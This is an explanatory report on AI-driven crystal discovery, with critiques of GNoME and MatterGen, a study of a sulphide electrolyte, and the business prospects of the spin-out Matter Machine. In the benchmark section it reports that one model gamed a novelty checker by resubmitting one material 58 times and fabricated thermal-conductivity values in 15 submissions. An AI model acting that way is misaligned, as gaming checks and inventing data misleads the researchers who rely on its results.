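This is a serious limitation for a company using Rosseinsky's approach, because his group's new phases often first appear as part of a mixed powder. The A-Lab's software also had a predicted X-ray pattern to match against. In the Liverpool searches, the probe structure usually differs from the real crystal, so its predicted pattern may be a poor guide. Software could still save time by flagging samples with unexplained peaks, but chemists would then have to isolate the phase and solve its structure.

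A second kind of measurement can help. In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, a 2024 paper from Cooper's group, a reaction counts as a success only if it passes two independent tests, mass spectrometry and nuclear magnetic resonance. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding mass spectrometry and electron microscopy to the A-Lab. Electron microscopy helped Rosseinsky's group find Ba₁₀Y₆Ti₄O₂₇.

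### Self-driving laboratories in 2025 and 2026

In a self-driving laboratory, software uses each result to choose the next experiment. A February 2026 survey by Brown and colleagues lists ten such systems for materials research. Only the A-Lab makes inorganic solids by reacting powders, and its corrected result of 36 compounds from 57 targets is still the leading figure for such work. Most of the others make thin films, polymers or liquid mixtures.

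Robots work much more slowly with powders than with liquids. In 2020 a mobile robot from Cooper's group carried out 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day. Its work included handling liquids, and it found light-driven catalysts six times as active as the first ones it tried. The A-Lab, which works with powders, carried out about 21 experiments a day.

The newer results for solids are narrower. In 2025 ARES, a system that grows carbon nanotubes from gas, optimised both their yield and their diameter in one series of experiments. *Enabling technology for accelerated discovery of supramolecular materials*, an October 2025 review, describes a robotic X-ray system that accurately measured how much of a titanium dioxide sample was anatase, one of its crystal forms. It needed only 3 milligrams of powder, whereas Hampson and colleagues' pellets typically weigh 100 to 250 milligrams. Using so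 little powder would help when ingredients are scarce, but anatase is a known phase, so the robot did not have to identify an unfamiliar one.

Most laboratory robots also depend on people when something goes wrong. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026) found that most of the systems it reviewed, including the A-Lab, follow fixed scripts and have little ability to adapt or recover from errors. The A-Lab's stations had an average fault rate of 3.9% over a year and a half. Staff nearby can manage faults at that rate, but they would soon stop a long unattended run.

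### What the Materials Innovation Factory offers

The Materials Innovation Factory, where Matter Machine is based, rents space to companies and gives them access to equipment, software and technical staff. According to the University of Liverpool's *The Liverpool Model*, partners keep the intellectual property they create there and share improvements to the common platform. If those terms apply to Matter Machine, it could keep the rights to a crystal it discovered there, but might have to share improvements to the shared machines or software.

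The university's description does not name any instruments, but the university ordered a machine called the Formulation Engine from the British automation company Labman for £2.5 million (Simpson, 2016, *Labman to Create the Formulation Engine*). A formulation is a blend such as a shampoo or a detergent, so the machine may be more useful to Unilever, the centre's co-founder, than to a company making ceramics. But Labman helped to build the A-Lab's station for weighing and mixing powders, so a supplier with the right experience already has a connection to the building.

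The centre also houses Cooper's mobile robots. UKRI's *Autonomous Mobile Robot Chemists*, the record of the grant that paid for them, describes a facility open to academic and industrial users, who can temporarily add their own equipment. The robots can place objects to within 0.12 millimetres, which is precise enough to operate many ordinary instruments. A company could in principle connect a furnace and a powder dispenser to them, but most of the uses listed so far involve making organic molecules, including work with AstraZeneca, GSK, Pfizer and Syngenta.

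Being in the building could save Matter Machine from buying expensive instruments. It could also put the company close to experienced staff and the roughly 80 industry researchers who worked there when the university applied for the grant. But the company would have to share the equipment, and waiting for a busy X-ray instrument could slow its work as much as a lack of robots.

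## Is it better to search narrowly or to generate millions of candidates?

Rosseinsky's group searches one phase field at a time, whereas Google DeepMind and Microsoft have used AI to propose thousands or millions of crystals at once from across the periodic table. On the published evidence, the narrow approach has done better at finding new crystal structures in the laboratory. The broad approach is a cheap way to screen for useful properties, and much of its software is free. Both approaches still depend on chemists to make the candidates and work out whether they are new.

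### How GNoME proposed 381,000 crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of proposing crystals with GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a system from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The first replaced some or all of the atoms of one element in known crystals with another element, which gave more than a billion candidates. The second started from a chemical formula alone and tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms.

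A neural network estimated the energies, and the researchers checked the most promising candidates with density functional theory (DFT). They added the results to the network's training data and repeated the process for six rounds in total. At first, DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the structures that the network picked as stable, but by the end it confirmed more than 80%.

The search produced 2.2 million structures with energies below the convex hull from earlier databases. Most of these were unstable relative to other new structures. When the researchers redrew the hull with all the new structures included, 381,000 lay on it.

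Merchant and colleagues did not make any of these crystals. Their best evidence that the list was realistic is that other chemists had independently made 736 of the structures. Strictly speaking, the crystals on the list were candidates, but Google's press release described "millions of new materials discovered", as 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* reported.

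### How MatterGen designs a crystal

Microsoft's MatterGen builds crystals from scratch instead of altering known ones. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained it on 607,683 calculated structures with up to 20 atoms in the unit cell. It is a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. During training, software gradually scrambles each crystal by blanking out its elements, shifting its atoms and distorting its unit cell, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To propose a new crystal, MatterGen applies the reverse steps to a random jumble of atoms.

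The researchers can also steer MatterGen towards a chosen property, such as stiffness or magnetism. They add small modules to the network and train them on crystals whose value for that property is already known.

Zeni and colleagues counted a structure as stable if its energy was within 100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom of the hull, twice the limit that the Liverpool group used for Li-Sn-S-Cl. Of the 1,024 structures they checked, 75% passed, but only 3% were below the hull. They counted a structure as new if it matched none of about 968,000 reference structures, and 61% met that test.

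For a laboratory trial, the researchers targeted bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a solid resists compression. They generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values, or 32,768 in all. Filters for novelty, stability and oxygen content cut these to 75. Experts picked four, and the team managed to make one, a tantalum-chromium oxide with the intended formula TaCr₂O₆.

The target for this oxide was 200 gigapascals. Four measurements averaged 158, with a maximum of 169. The researchers used the maximum because gaps in the powder sample had probably lowered the readings. Their claim to have come within 20% of the target depends on that choice, since the average is 21% too low.

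### What 32.6 million candidates led to

Antypov and colleagues published the Liverpool group's critique of this approach in April 2025. They argue that a calculated structure is only a proposal, and that the number of proposals is a poor measure of how much chemists have learned. They are not neutral, because they contrast large-scale screening with their own method, and Rosseinsky has since founded Matter Machine. But readers can check their examples against the original papers.

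One example is a search for solid electrolytes by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, swapped elements of equal charge in known crystals and then applied a series of filters:

| Requirement | Candidates left |
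|---|---|
| None (all the substituted crystals) | 32,598,079 |
| Predicted to be stable | 589,609 |
| Contains enough lithium and doesn't conduct electrons | 8,795 |
| Withstands the voltages in a battery | 583 |
| Lets lithium move easily in simulations | 147 |
| Cheap, soft and light enough | 23 |

The researchers tried to make three of the 23 finalists, along with a predicted new form of a known compound, Li₃YCl₆. All three attempts at lithium-only compounds produced the well-known form of Li₃YCl₆. The fourth target, Na₂LiYCl₆, had the same structure as the known compound Na₃YCl₆, with lithium replacing some of the sodium. The researchers then made a series with different proportions of sodium and lithium.

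Antypov and colleagues accurately describe the result as a solid solution between two known compounds, meaning that one element can replace another in varying proportions. However, comparing it with 32.6 million candidates makes the search look worse than it was, because that figure was the raw input and the chemists tested only four compounds.

The material conducted ions much less well than predicted. At 100 °C, Na₂LiYCl₆ had a conductivity of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ siemens per centimetre. The simulations had predicted about 55 times as much at room temperature, where ions normally move more slowly.

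The filters would also have excluded Li₇Si₂S₇I, the Liverpool group's best conductor. All 583 candidates that passed the voltage test contained oxygen, fluorine, chlorine or bromine, and Li₇Si₂S₇I contains none of them. The test is reasonable, since many sulphides break down at battery voltages. But a broad search can find only materials that pass its filters, and these would have ruled out an important discovery about how lithium moves.

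### How disorder inflates the count

The critique's strongest technical point is that a standard DFT calculation can represent a disordered solid, in which elements share sites at random, only as one or more ordered structures.

Suppose that elements A and B share eight sites equally. The number of ways to arrange them is

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

Two elements in equal numbers can be arranged on 16 sites in 12,870 ways. Many of these are the same arrangement in a different position or orientation, but the rest can enter a database as separate structures. Heating the ingredients in a furnace may produce a single disordered solid that corresponds to all of them. Changing the proportions of the two elements slightly gives another set of arrangements.

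Heat favours the disordered version. If a fraction *x* of the sites holds element A, random mixing lowers the free energy (the quantity that determines which form is stable at a given temperature) by about

$$-k_B T\,\big[x \ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\big]$$

for each shared site, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. For an equal mixture at 1,000 °C, this comes to 76 meV. An ordered arrangement has to save more energy than that to be the stable form. At absolute zero the term vanishes, so a calculation can favour an ordered arrangement that saves hardly any energy.

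The Liverpool group had encountered this in its own work on YBa₂Fe₃O₈, an oxide in which the chemists wanted to replace some of the iron with other metals. Using calculations on ordered arrangements, they correctly identified which metals would fit. A further calculation predicted that the metals would mix at furnace temperatures, and they did. The ordered models had helped the chemists find new compositions, but none of the ordered structures formed.

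Antypov and colleagues apply this argument to GNoME's claim to have found 45,500 new structural prototypes, or basic patterns of atoms. Software counted a prototype as new if no known crystal had the same combination of symmetry and atomic sites. Modelling a disordered crystal as ordered changes both, so the software may have counted many variants of the same crystal as new prototypes.

The Liverpool group's probe structures have the same defect, but the group uses them only to decide where to look. Antypov and colleagues accept that large collections of predicted crystals could serve the same purpose.

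### An independent check of GNoME

Cheetham and Seshadri, experimental chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had already raised similar objections in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They examined GNoME's public lists and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

Some entries were chemically odd, such as TbSmF₃₀, which had 30 fluorine atoms for only two metal atoms, with many of the fluorine atoms paired as molecules. More than 41,000 of the 384,870 entries in the main list, about 11%, contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, so few of those entries are likely to have industrial uses.

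Many entries also gave separate sites to elements that are hard to tell apart chemically, such as terbium and samarium. Ordering elements this way usually lowers a crystal's symmetry, and the effect is visible across GNoME's list. The four most common symmetry groups there made up about a third of the entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common groups in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of known crystals.

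Cheetham and Seshadri then picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known type of structure. If a quarter of the whole list had new structures, ten random picks would all have known structures about one time in 18. The test therefore makes it unlikely that most entries are structurally new, but thousands still could be. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds and found its overall compositions credible.

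In a brief public reply, a DeepMind spokesperson said the company stood by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. The reply doesn't address the specific examples. Critics have since called for the paper's retraction because they say many of the structures are duplicates, according to *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, a news story reposted on a discussion forum.

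### Was MatterGen's oxide new?

The one material that Zeni and colleagues made from MatterGen's proposals is also disordered. MatterGen's proposal placed tantalum and chromium on separate sites, but in the sample the two elements shared sites. The sample had the structure of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide. Antypov and colleagues describe the material as a disordered variant of this familiar structure, which agrees with the original paper.

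In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) went further and reanalysed Microsoft's X-ray data. He concluded that the sample was a slightly chromium-rich version of TaCrO₄, a compound first reported in 1971. TaCrO₄ was in the reference set Microsoft used to check for novelty, and three ordered versions of it were in MatterGen's training data.

Juelsholt also found a mistake in the original analysis. Atoms in a crystal always vibrate, which weakens some X-ray peaks, but Microsoft's model set these vibrations to zero. This distorted the estimated proportions of the metals. With realistic vibrations, the composition came out as Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ instead of the Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂ Microsoft reported. He cautions that his figure could also be off, because the details of the instrument are not public.

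The charges of the ions support the same conclusion. Tantalum usually has a charge of +5, chromium +3 and oxygen −2. With these charges, TaCrO₄ balances, with 8 positive and 8 negative. TaCr₂O₆ has 11 positive and 12 negative, so half the chromium would need the less common charge of +4. A referee raised this problem before publication, according to the *Peer Review File* (2025) that accompanies the MatterGen paper. Microsoft's researchers replied that the sample contained chromium with both charges.

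In the same file, the researchers responded to the broader criticism. They had added 117,652 disordered crystals to their reference set and written software to recognise ordered versions of them. They also conceded that energies calculated at absolute zero can make low-symmetry crystals look more stable than they are. They still called the oxide new because nobody had reported that exact composition.

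Juelsholt's case against its novelty is convincing, but his argument that MatterGen should have proposed TaCrO₄ is weaker. He points out that TaCrO₄ has a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, higher than the 169 of Microsoft's sample, but Microsoft had asked for materials near 200, not the stiffest possible one. He found no other published MatterGen proposal that matched a known compound, apart from some iron-based oxides that Microsoft had already flagged as probably disordered.

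### The case for working at scale

The narrow approach isn't much better on success rate alone. Each of the two broad-search teams tried four targets and made roughly one. Only two of the Liverpool group's first six Li-Sn-S-Cl samples showed signs of a new phase. But the group kept adjusting the composition, whereas a team testing a list of candidates tends to move on when a target fails.

The broad approach can find many promising materials quickly. Chen and colleagues finished their screening in less than 80 hours on about 1,000 virtual machines, and the results included many electrolytes that other researchers had spent a decade finding. A September 2026 review, *Low-Dimensional Materials*, describes a screen of more than 150,000 crystals for materials with thin, weakly bound layers. The screen found 887 that might peel apart into sheets and were missing from the standard databases of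 such materials. That list would be useful to a chemist looking for a layered material, even if many of the entries proved useless.

The second advantage is design for a chosen property. Zeni and colleagues gave MatterGen and conventional screening 180 DFT calculations each to find very stiff materials. MatterGen found 106 structures above 400 gigapascals, and screening found 40. Tian Xie, who led the work, told Nature that this approach is "much more efficient than using brute force to create millions of candidates". The Liverpool group's PhaseSelect can estimate whether a phase field might contain a good magnet, but it can't propose the crystal.

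These systems also improve with more data. GNoME's error followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in training data cut it by about the same fraction. Training MatterGen on a larger dataset increased its output of stable, distinct and new structures by 70%. Merchant and colleagues also used GNoME's calculations to train a fast model of the forces between atoms. The Liverpool group's FUSE program relies on a similar model, CHGNet, so narrow searches benefit from large databases too.

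But more data won't automatically lead to more unusual crystals. Metni, Ruple and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative models for crystalline materials* that the databases contain far more of some elements and structure types than others. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications*, a 2026 study by outside users of MatterGen, reports the effects of this imbalance. Diffusion models work well for oxides and nitrides but much less well for carbides and compounds rich in rare earths, and they become unreliable above 20 atoms per unit cell. The Liverpool group's 2017 phase with 102 distinct atomic sites is far beyond that limit.

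Simpler methods are also competitive. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025) compared four generative models with two older techniques. One of the older techniques, swapping similar ions in known compounds, was better at producing stable new materials, though many closely resembled the originals. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks. The Liverpool group values this kind of novelty most, which may explain why it uses generative AI to supply starting structures for FUSE.

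### Predicting whether a candidate can be made

Laboratory tests of generative models are rare. In a May talk, Szymanski (2025) counted 485 papers on generative AI for materials and only one with experimental validation. Researchers have since tried to predict which candidates are worth testing in the laboratory.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, trained models to estimate synthesisability, or how likely it is that chemists can make a structure. Like the Liverpool group, they had examples of success but no reliable examples of failure, so they treated crystals that exist only in calculations as unlabelled, since some may be possible to make. The first of their two models gave a passing score to 84% of 2,019 recently made structures that it had not seen in training. In a separate test, it gave a passing score to only 22% of the theoretical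 structures.

The researchers applied both models to 554,054 GNoME candidates, and 92,310 passed, or one in six. They also checked 17 candidates that matched compounds chemists had already made. The filter rejected six of these known compounds, or about a third.

About 65% of the compounds known to be makeable passed the filter, compared with 17% of all candidates, so a candidate that passes is roughly four times as likely to be makeable as one picked at random. That would save a lot of laboratory time, but the estimate is based on only 17 compounds. It may also be too high, because the researchers had tuned one of the models on recently made crystals.

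CrysVCD, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applies chemical rules earlier in the process. *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling* (2025) describes how it generates a formula in which the charges balance before arranging the atoms. COMGEN, the Liverpool group's rule-based program, uses the same charge rule. The rule avoids a lot of wasted computing, but it can be too strict. Merchant and colleagues relaxed it for GNoME because it excludes real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄, in which the usual charges don't balance.

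In August 2026, Winn reported in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* that nearly 70% of CrysVCD's structures passed a demanding stability test. The test simulates small vibrations of the atoms to check whether any would make the crystal collapse into another structure. This is a good result for a generator, but the test is only a calculation, and a crystal that passes may be impossible to make.

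### What general AI models can do

GNoME and MatterGen are specialised systems. A newer idea is that general language models, the type behind chatbots, could run the search themselves by writing code and using standard simulation software. *Material Discovery Bench* tests this, though it comes from Discovered Materials, a company with a commercial interest in the field it is measuring.

The task is to find an electrical insulator that conducts heat well, which could help cool stacked computer chips. A candidate must meet targets for heat conduction, electrical behaviour and strength, and its atoms must be stable against small vibrations. The model must also propose a recipe for making it as a thin film. In results available in August 2026, seven models had proposed more than 500 materials that passed the computational tests. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four per run.

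Only one of the 500 or so had a plausible recipe. The company published verdicts for the four models below:

| Model | Recipes graded | Critically flawed | Worth trying but unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 160 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 222 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The most common flaw was that the recipe had no reasonable route to the intended phase. A language model graded the recipes using criteria from thin-film specialists, who also reviewed its grades. The low scores are therefore judgements about recipes, not failed experiments. The company was trying to make the one plausible material but had not reported a result. Thin films are also made differently from the powders that Rosseinsky's group heats in furnaces, so the scores may not apply to the group's kind of chemistry.

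In one run of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger unit cells. The novelty checker checked only the unit cell, so it accepted each version as new. In another run, the model made up heat conduction values in 15 submissions in a row.

These results will soon be out of date. AI companies have released stronger models since August that the leaderboard does not include. A model that can run simulations for hours and search the literature could improve at recipes fairly fast, because chemists have published tens of thousands of them.

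### What would still set a small company apart

Software for proposing candidates is unlikely to protect Matter Machine from competitors for long. Microsoft gives away MatterGen's code, training data and instructions for adapting it, under a licence that allows commercial use. The Liverpool group has also published its main methods. Matter Machine can use free tools too, so better general models would lower its costs, but they would also lower every competitor's costs.

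AI models could also match some chemical expertise. One of MatterGen's three failed targets was a chromium-molybdenum oxide. A referee pointed out that a 1978 paper had described making it at high pressure, so it was no surprise that Microsoft's researchers couldn't make it at ordinary pressure. An experienced chemist might know about that paper, but an AI model with access to the journal could also find it.

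Unpublished laboratory results would be harder to copy, especially the failures that public databases leave out. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), a review of AI in battery research, recommends feeding laboratory results back into the models to guide the next round. It cites Chen and colleagues' search as an example that lacked this step, since the laboratory results came at the end.

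A small company could collect a useful amount of such data. At 48 X-ray scans a day, the limit of the Liverpool group's oxide workflow, a laboratory would record 12,000 results in 250 working days. That is a respectable number compared with the 33,343 published procedures on which the A-Lab trained its recipe software, and it could include every failure. The data would be most useful within one family of materials, since a failed oxide reaction is little help in working out how to make a sulphide. A company that moved between batteries, catalysts and electronics would therefore build this advantage more slowly than one that stayed in one field.

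The ability to identify what has formed may remain an advantage for even longer. Peer reviewers at Nature missed the error in Microsoft's analysis, and a crystallographer found it only by working through the raw data. Rosseinsky's group has solved much harder structures, including Li₇Si₂S₇I, which has 15 kinds of lithium site. That skill depends on particular people and good measurements, and it is not public how much access to either Matter Machine has secured from the university.

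## How could a newly discovered crystal earn money?

A company that discovers a useful crystal can charge industrial partners for the research, license a patent, sell its software or make the material itself. The largest payments usually come only after years of further work, because customers need a material they can buy in bulk and rely on inside a product. Li₇Si₂S₇I, the Liverpool group's fast lithium conductor, has worked in a laboratory battery, but most of the work needed to use it in a commercial battery remains.

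### From a gram of powder to a battery

Li₇Si₂S₇I is a sulphide electrolyte, a solid lithium conductor in which most of the anions are sulphur. *Fast-Charging Solid-State Li Batteries* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that battery developers like this family because its best members conduct as well as liquid electrolytes and the powder is soft enough to press into a dense layer without heating. But Li₇Si₂S₇I is unlikely to sell on conductivity alone, since another sulphide, reported in 2016, reaches 0.025 siemens per centimetre, about two and a half times as much.

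The first practical problem is moisture in the air. The review *All-Solid-State Lithium–Sulfur Batteries* notes that sulphides react with moisture and give off hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas, so a factory has to keep its air extremely dry. Iodine may help. Researchers left a related compound, Li₄PS₄I, in air at 40% humidity for an hour and detected no hydrogen sulphide, which they attribute to a protective barrier of lithium iodide and water. But that compound conducts only about a hundredth as well as Li₇Si₂S₇I, and the Liverpool group lists no humid-air test among the measurements on its own material.

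The electrolyte also has to withstand contact with both electrodes. According to Yu and colleagues, sulphide ions start to lose electrons at 2 to 2.5 volts relative to lithium metal, and the Liverpool test cell ran from 2.5 to 4.3 volts. The products of this breakdown impede the movement of lithium and reduce the battery's capacity, so developers often coat the grains of the positive electrode to keep the two materials apart. At the negative electrode, lithium metal reacts with sulphides that contain silicon, but iodine can help by forming a protective layer of lithium iodide. Li₇Si₂S₇I contains both elements, and only long tests can show which effect is stronger. *Characterizing Electrode Materials and Interfaces in Solid-State Batteries* describes cases where the layer that forms between electrolyte and electrode determines how well a cell works, even when the electrolyte conducts very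 well.

The Liverpool battery test used only 5 milliamps per gram of lithium cobalt oxide in the positive electrode. The US Advanced Battery Consortium, an alliance of carmakers, wants car batteries to reach 80% charge in 15 minutes. If lithium cobalt oxide stores 140 milliamp-hours per gram, a typical value, that target requires

$$\frac{0.8 \times 140}{0.25} = 448 \text{ milliamps per gram}$$

or about 90 times the current in the test.

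A sulphide with silicon and iodine can last a long time in the right cell. In *Realizing long-cycling all-solid-state Li-In/TiS₂ batteries*, researchers charged and discharged a cell almost 62,500 times with an electrolyte of lithium, silicon, arsenic, sulphur and iodine. The current per square centimetre was about 100 times that in the Liverpool battery. However, they used titanium disulphide as the positive electrode, which works at a much lower voltage than lithium cobalt oxide and so does less damage to a sulphide. They also replaced pure lithium with a lithium-indium alloy and squeezed the cell at about 300 times atmospheric pressure. Pressure keeps the solid grains in contact as they swell and shrink, but a car battery would need heavy clamps to maintain this much.

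### Making kilograms of it

The Liverpool chemists made their pure sample in a furnace from just 0.93 grams of ingredients. *Comparative Advances in Sulfide and Halide Electrolytes* describes this method as good for conductivity but hard to scale up because it takes a lot of time and energy. It describes two alternatives, ball milling and wet chemistry. Ball milling uses the impact of hard balls to drive the reaction, needs no solvent and is easier to scale up. Wet chemistry gives better control over particle size, which affects how well the powder fills the spaces inside an electrode, but the manufacturer has to remove the solvent without damaging the product.

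Milling doesn't always remove the need for a furnace. In *Tailored Redox-Active Catholytes Enabling High-Rate and High-Loading All-Solid-State Lithium-Sulfur Batteries*, researchers milled 1.5-gram batches of a silicon-phosphorus sulphide for 12 hours and then heated them at 525 °C for 90 hours. Versions with a little iodide needed only 8 hours of heating. A small change of recipe can therefore save days in the furnace, which is encouraging for Li₇Si₂S₇I. But when Han and colleagues replaced some of that material's iodine with chlorine, the powders became less pure as the chlorine content or the furnace temperature rose.

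The Liverpool group measured the conductivity on pellets heated until they reached 96% of their maximum density. A manufacturer would prefer to press the powder cold, but the resulting layer might conduct less well.

A rough calculation shows the quantities a carmaker would need. Suppose that a 60-kilowatt-hour battery stores 0.015 watt-hours per square centimetre of cell, with an electrolyte layer 0.005 centimetres thick. If Li₇Si₂S₇I has a density of about 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre, the layer weighs

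$$\frac{60{,}000}{0.015} \times 0.005 \times 2.2 = 44{,}000 \text{ grams}$$

That is 44 kilograms per car, or about 47,000 of the Liverpool batches, not counting any electrolyte inside the electrodes. These figures are illustrative, and a thinner layer would need less.

The article *Solid Electrolytes* describes the ingredients of Li₇Si₂S₇I as non-toxic and "earth-abundant". Silicon and sulphur are abundant, but iodine is rarer than lithium in the Earth's crust and makes up 28% of the compound's weight. The battery above would contain about 12 kilograms of iodine. The US Geological Survey puts world production at a little over 30,000 tonnes a year, so fewer than three million cars with this battery would use up a year's supply. The need for iodine could be a serious obstacle to a mass-market product, though it would not prevent a specialised one.

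Li₇Si₂S₇I has one clear cost advantage, because it reaches a high conductivity without germanium. A well-known germanium electrolyte, Li₁₀GeP₂S₁₂, conducts at 0.012 siemens per centimetre. *Sulfide and Oxide Inorganic Solid Electrolytes for All-Solid-State Li Batteries* describes a silicon version developed as a cheaper alternative, but it reached only 0.0023. A manufacturer would also have to pay for purity, however. The Liverpool chemists made their own lithium sulphide and silicon sulphide to keep out oxygen, and a manufacturer would need similarly pure supplies by the tonne.

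The last step is customer qualification, in which a buyer checks that the material works in its product. A battery maker would typically begin with powder samples and small cells, then build full-sized cells, which a carmaker would test for safety, ageing and performance in heat and cold. The buyer also needs to know that every batch will behave the same way, so the later tests must use powder from the production line. The Liverpool papers describe laboratory cells, and the funding announcement mentions no customer trials.

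### How much time could faster discovery save?

In 2011 the US government's Materials Genome Initiative estimated that new materials typically take 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use. Lithium cobalt oxide was at the fast end of that range. Chemists reported it as a battery electrode in 1980, and lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991. Sulphide electrolytes have been slower. *Solid state ionics* dates one important crystalline family to 2001, but Yu and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that fast-charging solid-state batteries had not reached the market.

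Discovery is only part of that time. As an illustration, suppose that it takes 3 years of a 15-year path. Halving it would save

$$\frac{1.5}{15} = 10\%$$

of the total, while halving the other 12 years would save 40%.

Better software could shorten the search for elements and proportions, and could help chemists find a variant if a material fails in air or in contact with an electrode. It would help much less with building a production line or with ageing tests, which take months or years because customers want to know how a product behaves after long use.

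Faster discovery may be more valuable for the number of attempts it allows. If every new material had an independent 10% chance of surviving development, a company with one material would succeed 10% of the time. With five, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

These numbers are also illustrative. The drawback is that somebody has to pay to develop all five, and development usually costs far more than discovery.

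### Four ways to get paid

The main difference between the business models is who pays for that development.

| Route | Who pays for development | When cash arrives | What the discoverer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid research | Mostly the industrial partner | During the project | Fees, and any rights it negotiates |
| Patent licence | Mostly the manufacturer | Some at signing, the rest after sales begin | Usually a small percentage of sales |
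| Software | The software company builds the product, customers develop materials | When customers subscribe | Subscription income, usually with no share in the materials |
| Making the material | The discoverer and its investors | After the plant works and customers approve the product | The whole profit, or the whole loss |

CuspAI is a prominent example of the partnership model. *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has launched an "AI Materials Foundry" with more than 45 partners. In SCI's *CuspAI's 'AI Materials Foundry' aims to fix materials discovery bottleneck*, chief executive Chad Edwards cites "exclusive data access and close customer partnerships" among the company's strengths. A partner may not have a paid contract, so the number of partners doesn't show how much money the foundry brings in.

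The hardest negotiation in paid research is usually over who owns the results. A battery company that funds a whole search will probably want exclusive rights to any electrolyte the search produces. The discoverer might accept that but keep the rights to use the same crystal in other products, such as sensors. Rosseinsky has experience working with industry. The University of Liverpool lists him as co-leader of the Cleaner Futures Prosperity Partnership, part of a British scheme in which businesses and the public research funder share the cost of university research. Those projects belong to the university and do not provide income for Matter Machine.

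A company can license its technology without owning a factory, but the process can take many years. Ceres Power, spun out of Imperial College London in 2001, designs ceramic fuel cells and licenses the technology to manufacturers. One licensee, South Korea's Doosan, began mass production in 2025. Ceres provides a working design and the knowledge of how to build it, which is much more than a formula for a new crystal. A licensee that had to work out the production method itself would expect to pay less.

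If a manufacturer sold £100 million of a new electrolyte each year, a 3% royalty would earn the discoverer £3 million. If the discoverer made the electrolyte itself, the same sales at a 15% profit margin would earn it £15 million, but it would first have to finance the plant and cover its costs until customers approved the product. A small company might prefer a licence to avoid those early expenses, even if manufacturing could eventually earn several times as much. These percentages are illustrative. Solid Power, a Colorado company that makes sulphide electrolytes, has combined these models. It supplies material to battery developers and has also worked with BMW under development agreements.

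Software can bring in money sooner than a new crystal. Mundell reports in *Materials AI spinout Polaron raises $8 million in seed funding* that Polaron, another Imperial spin-out, went from early customer trials to full deployment in about a year. Its software learns from images how a manufacturing process affects a material's microscopic structure. In one project, it helped increase the energy density of a battery electrode by more than 10%. Customers can use it on materials they already make, so Polaron doesn't have to wait for a new crystal to reach the market.

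Alix Trébaol, whose firm invested in Polaron, argues that AI is "commoditising atomistic discovery" and that the winners will be companies that can predict whether a material is practical to manufacture. She has a financial interest in that view, but free tools such as MatterGen support her first claim. Software that used Matter Machine's private laboratory results might be easier to sell, but it would help customers find materials that the company could have owned.

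### What could it patent?

A patent on a new compound can stop others from making or selling it for up to 20 years after filing, in the countries where the patent is in force. In the illustrative 15-year path, a company that filed at the end of the three-year discovery stage would launch 12 years later, with eight years of protection left. Halving the discovery stage would bring filing and launch forward by 18 months but still leave eight years of protection after launch, while halving the development stage would leave 14. A company that relies on patents therefore gains more from faster development than from faster discovery, unless it is racing a competitor to file first.

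Publication also limits what the company can patent, because European law generally excludes anything that was public before the filing date. Rosseinsky's group published Li₇Si₂S₇I in early 2024, so a European patent on the compound itself would need an earlier filing date. Later patents could still cover new variants, production methods or protective coatings if these were inventive enough.

Under British law, employers normally own inventions that employees make as part of their jobs. Any patents from the group's university research would therefore probably belong to the University of Liverpool at first, perhaps jointly with collaborators' employers, and Matter Machine would need to buy or license them. IP Group named no patents in its announcement. Han and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest in a paper published in June 2026, four months before the announcement, but that doesn't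 establish whether the university has filed any patent applications. Readers can check patent registers, although new applications usually remain secret for about 18 months.

### Which markets has Matter Machine named?

Matter Machine has not announced a revenue model. Its plan to approach partners "across multiple sectors" fits paid research best. IP Group says in its notes to editors that the company "was founded to develop novel materials", which suggests that it wants a share in the materials as well as fees. A likely compromise is for partners to pay for searches while Matter Machine keeps some rights to any materials found.

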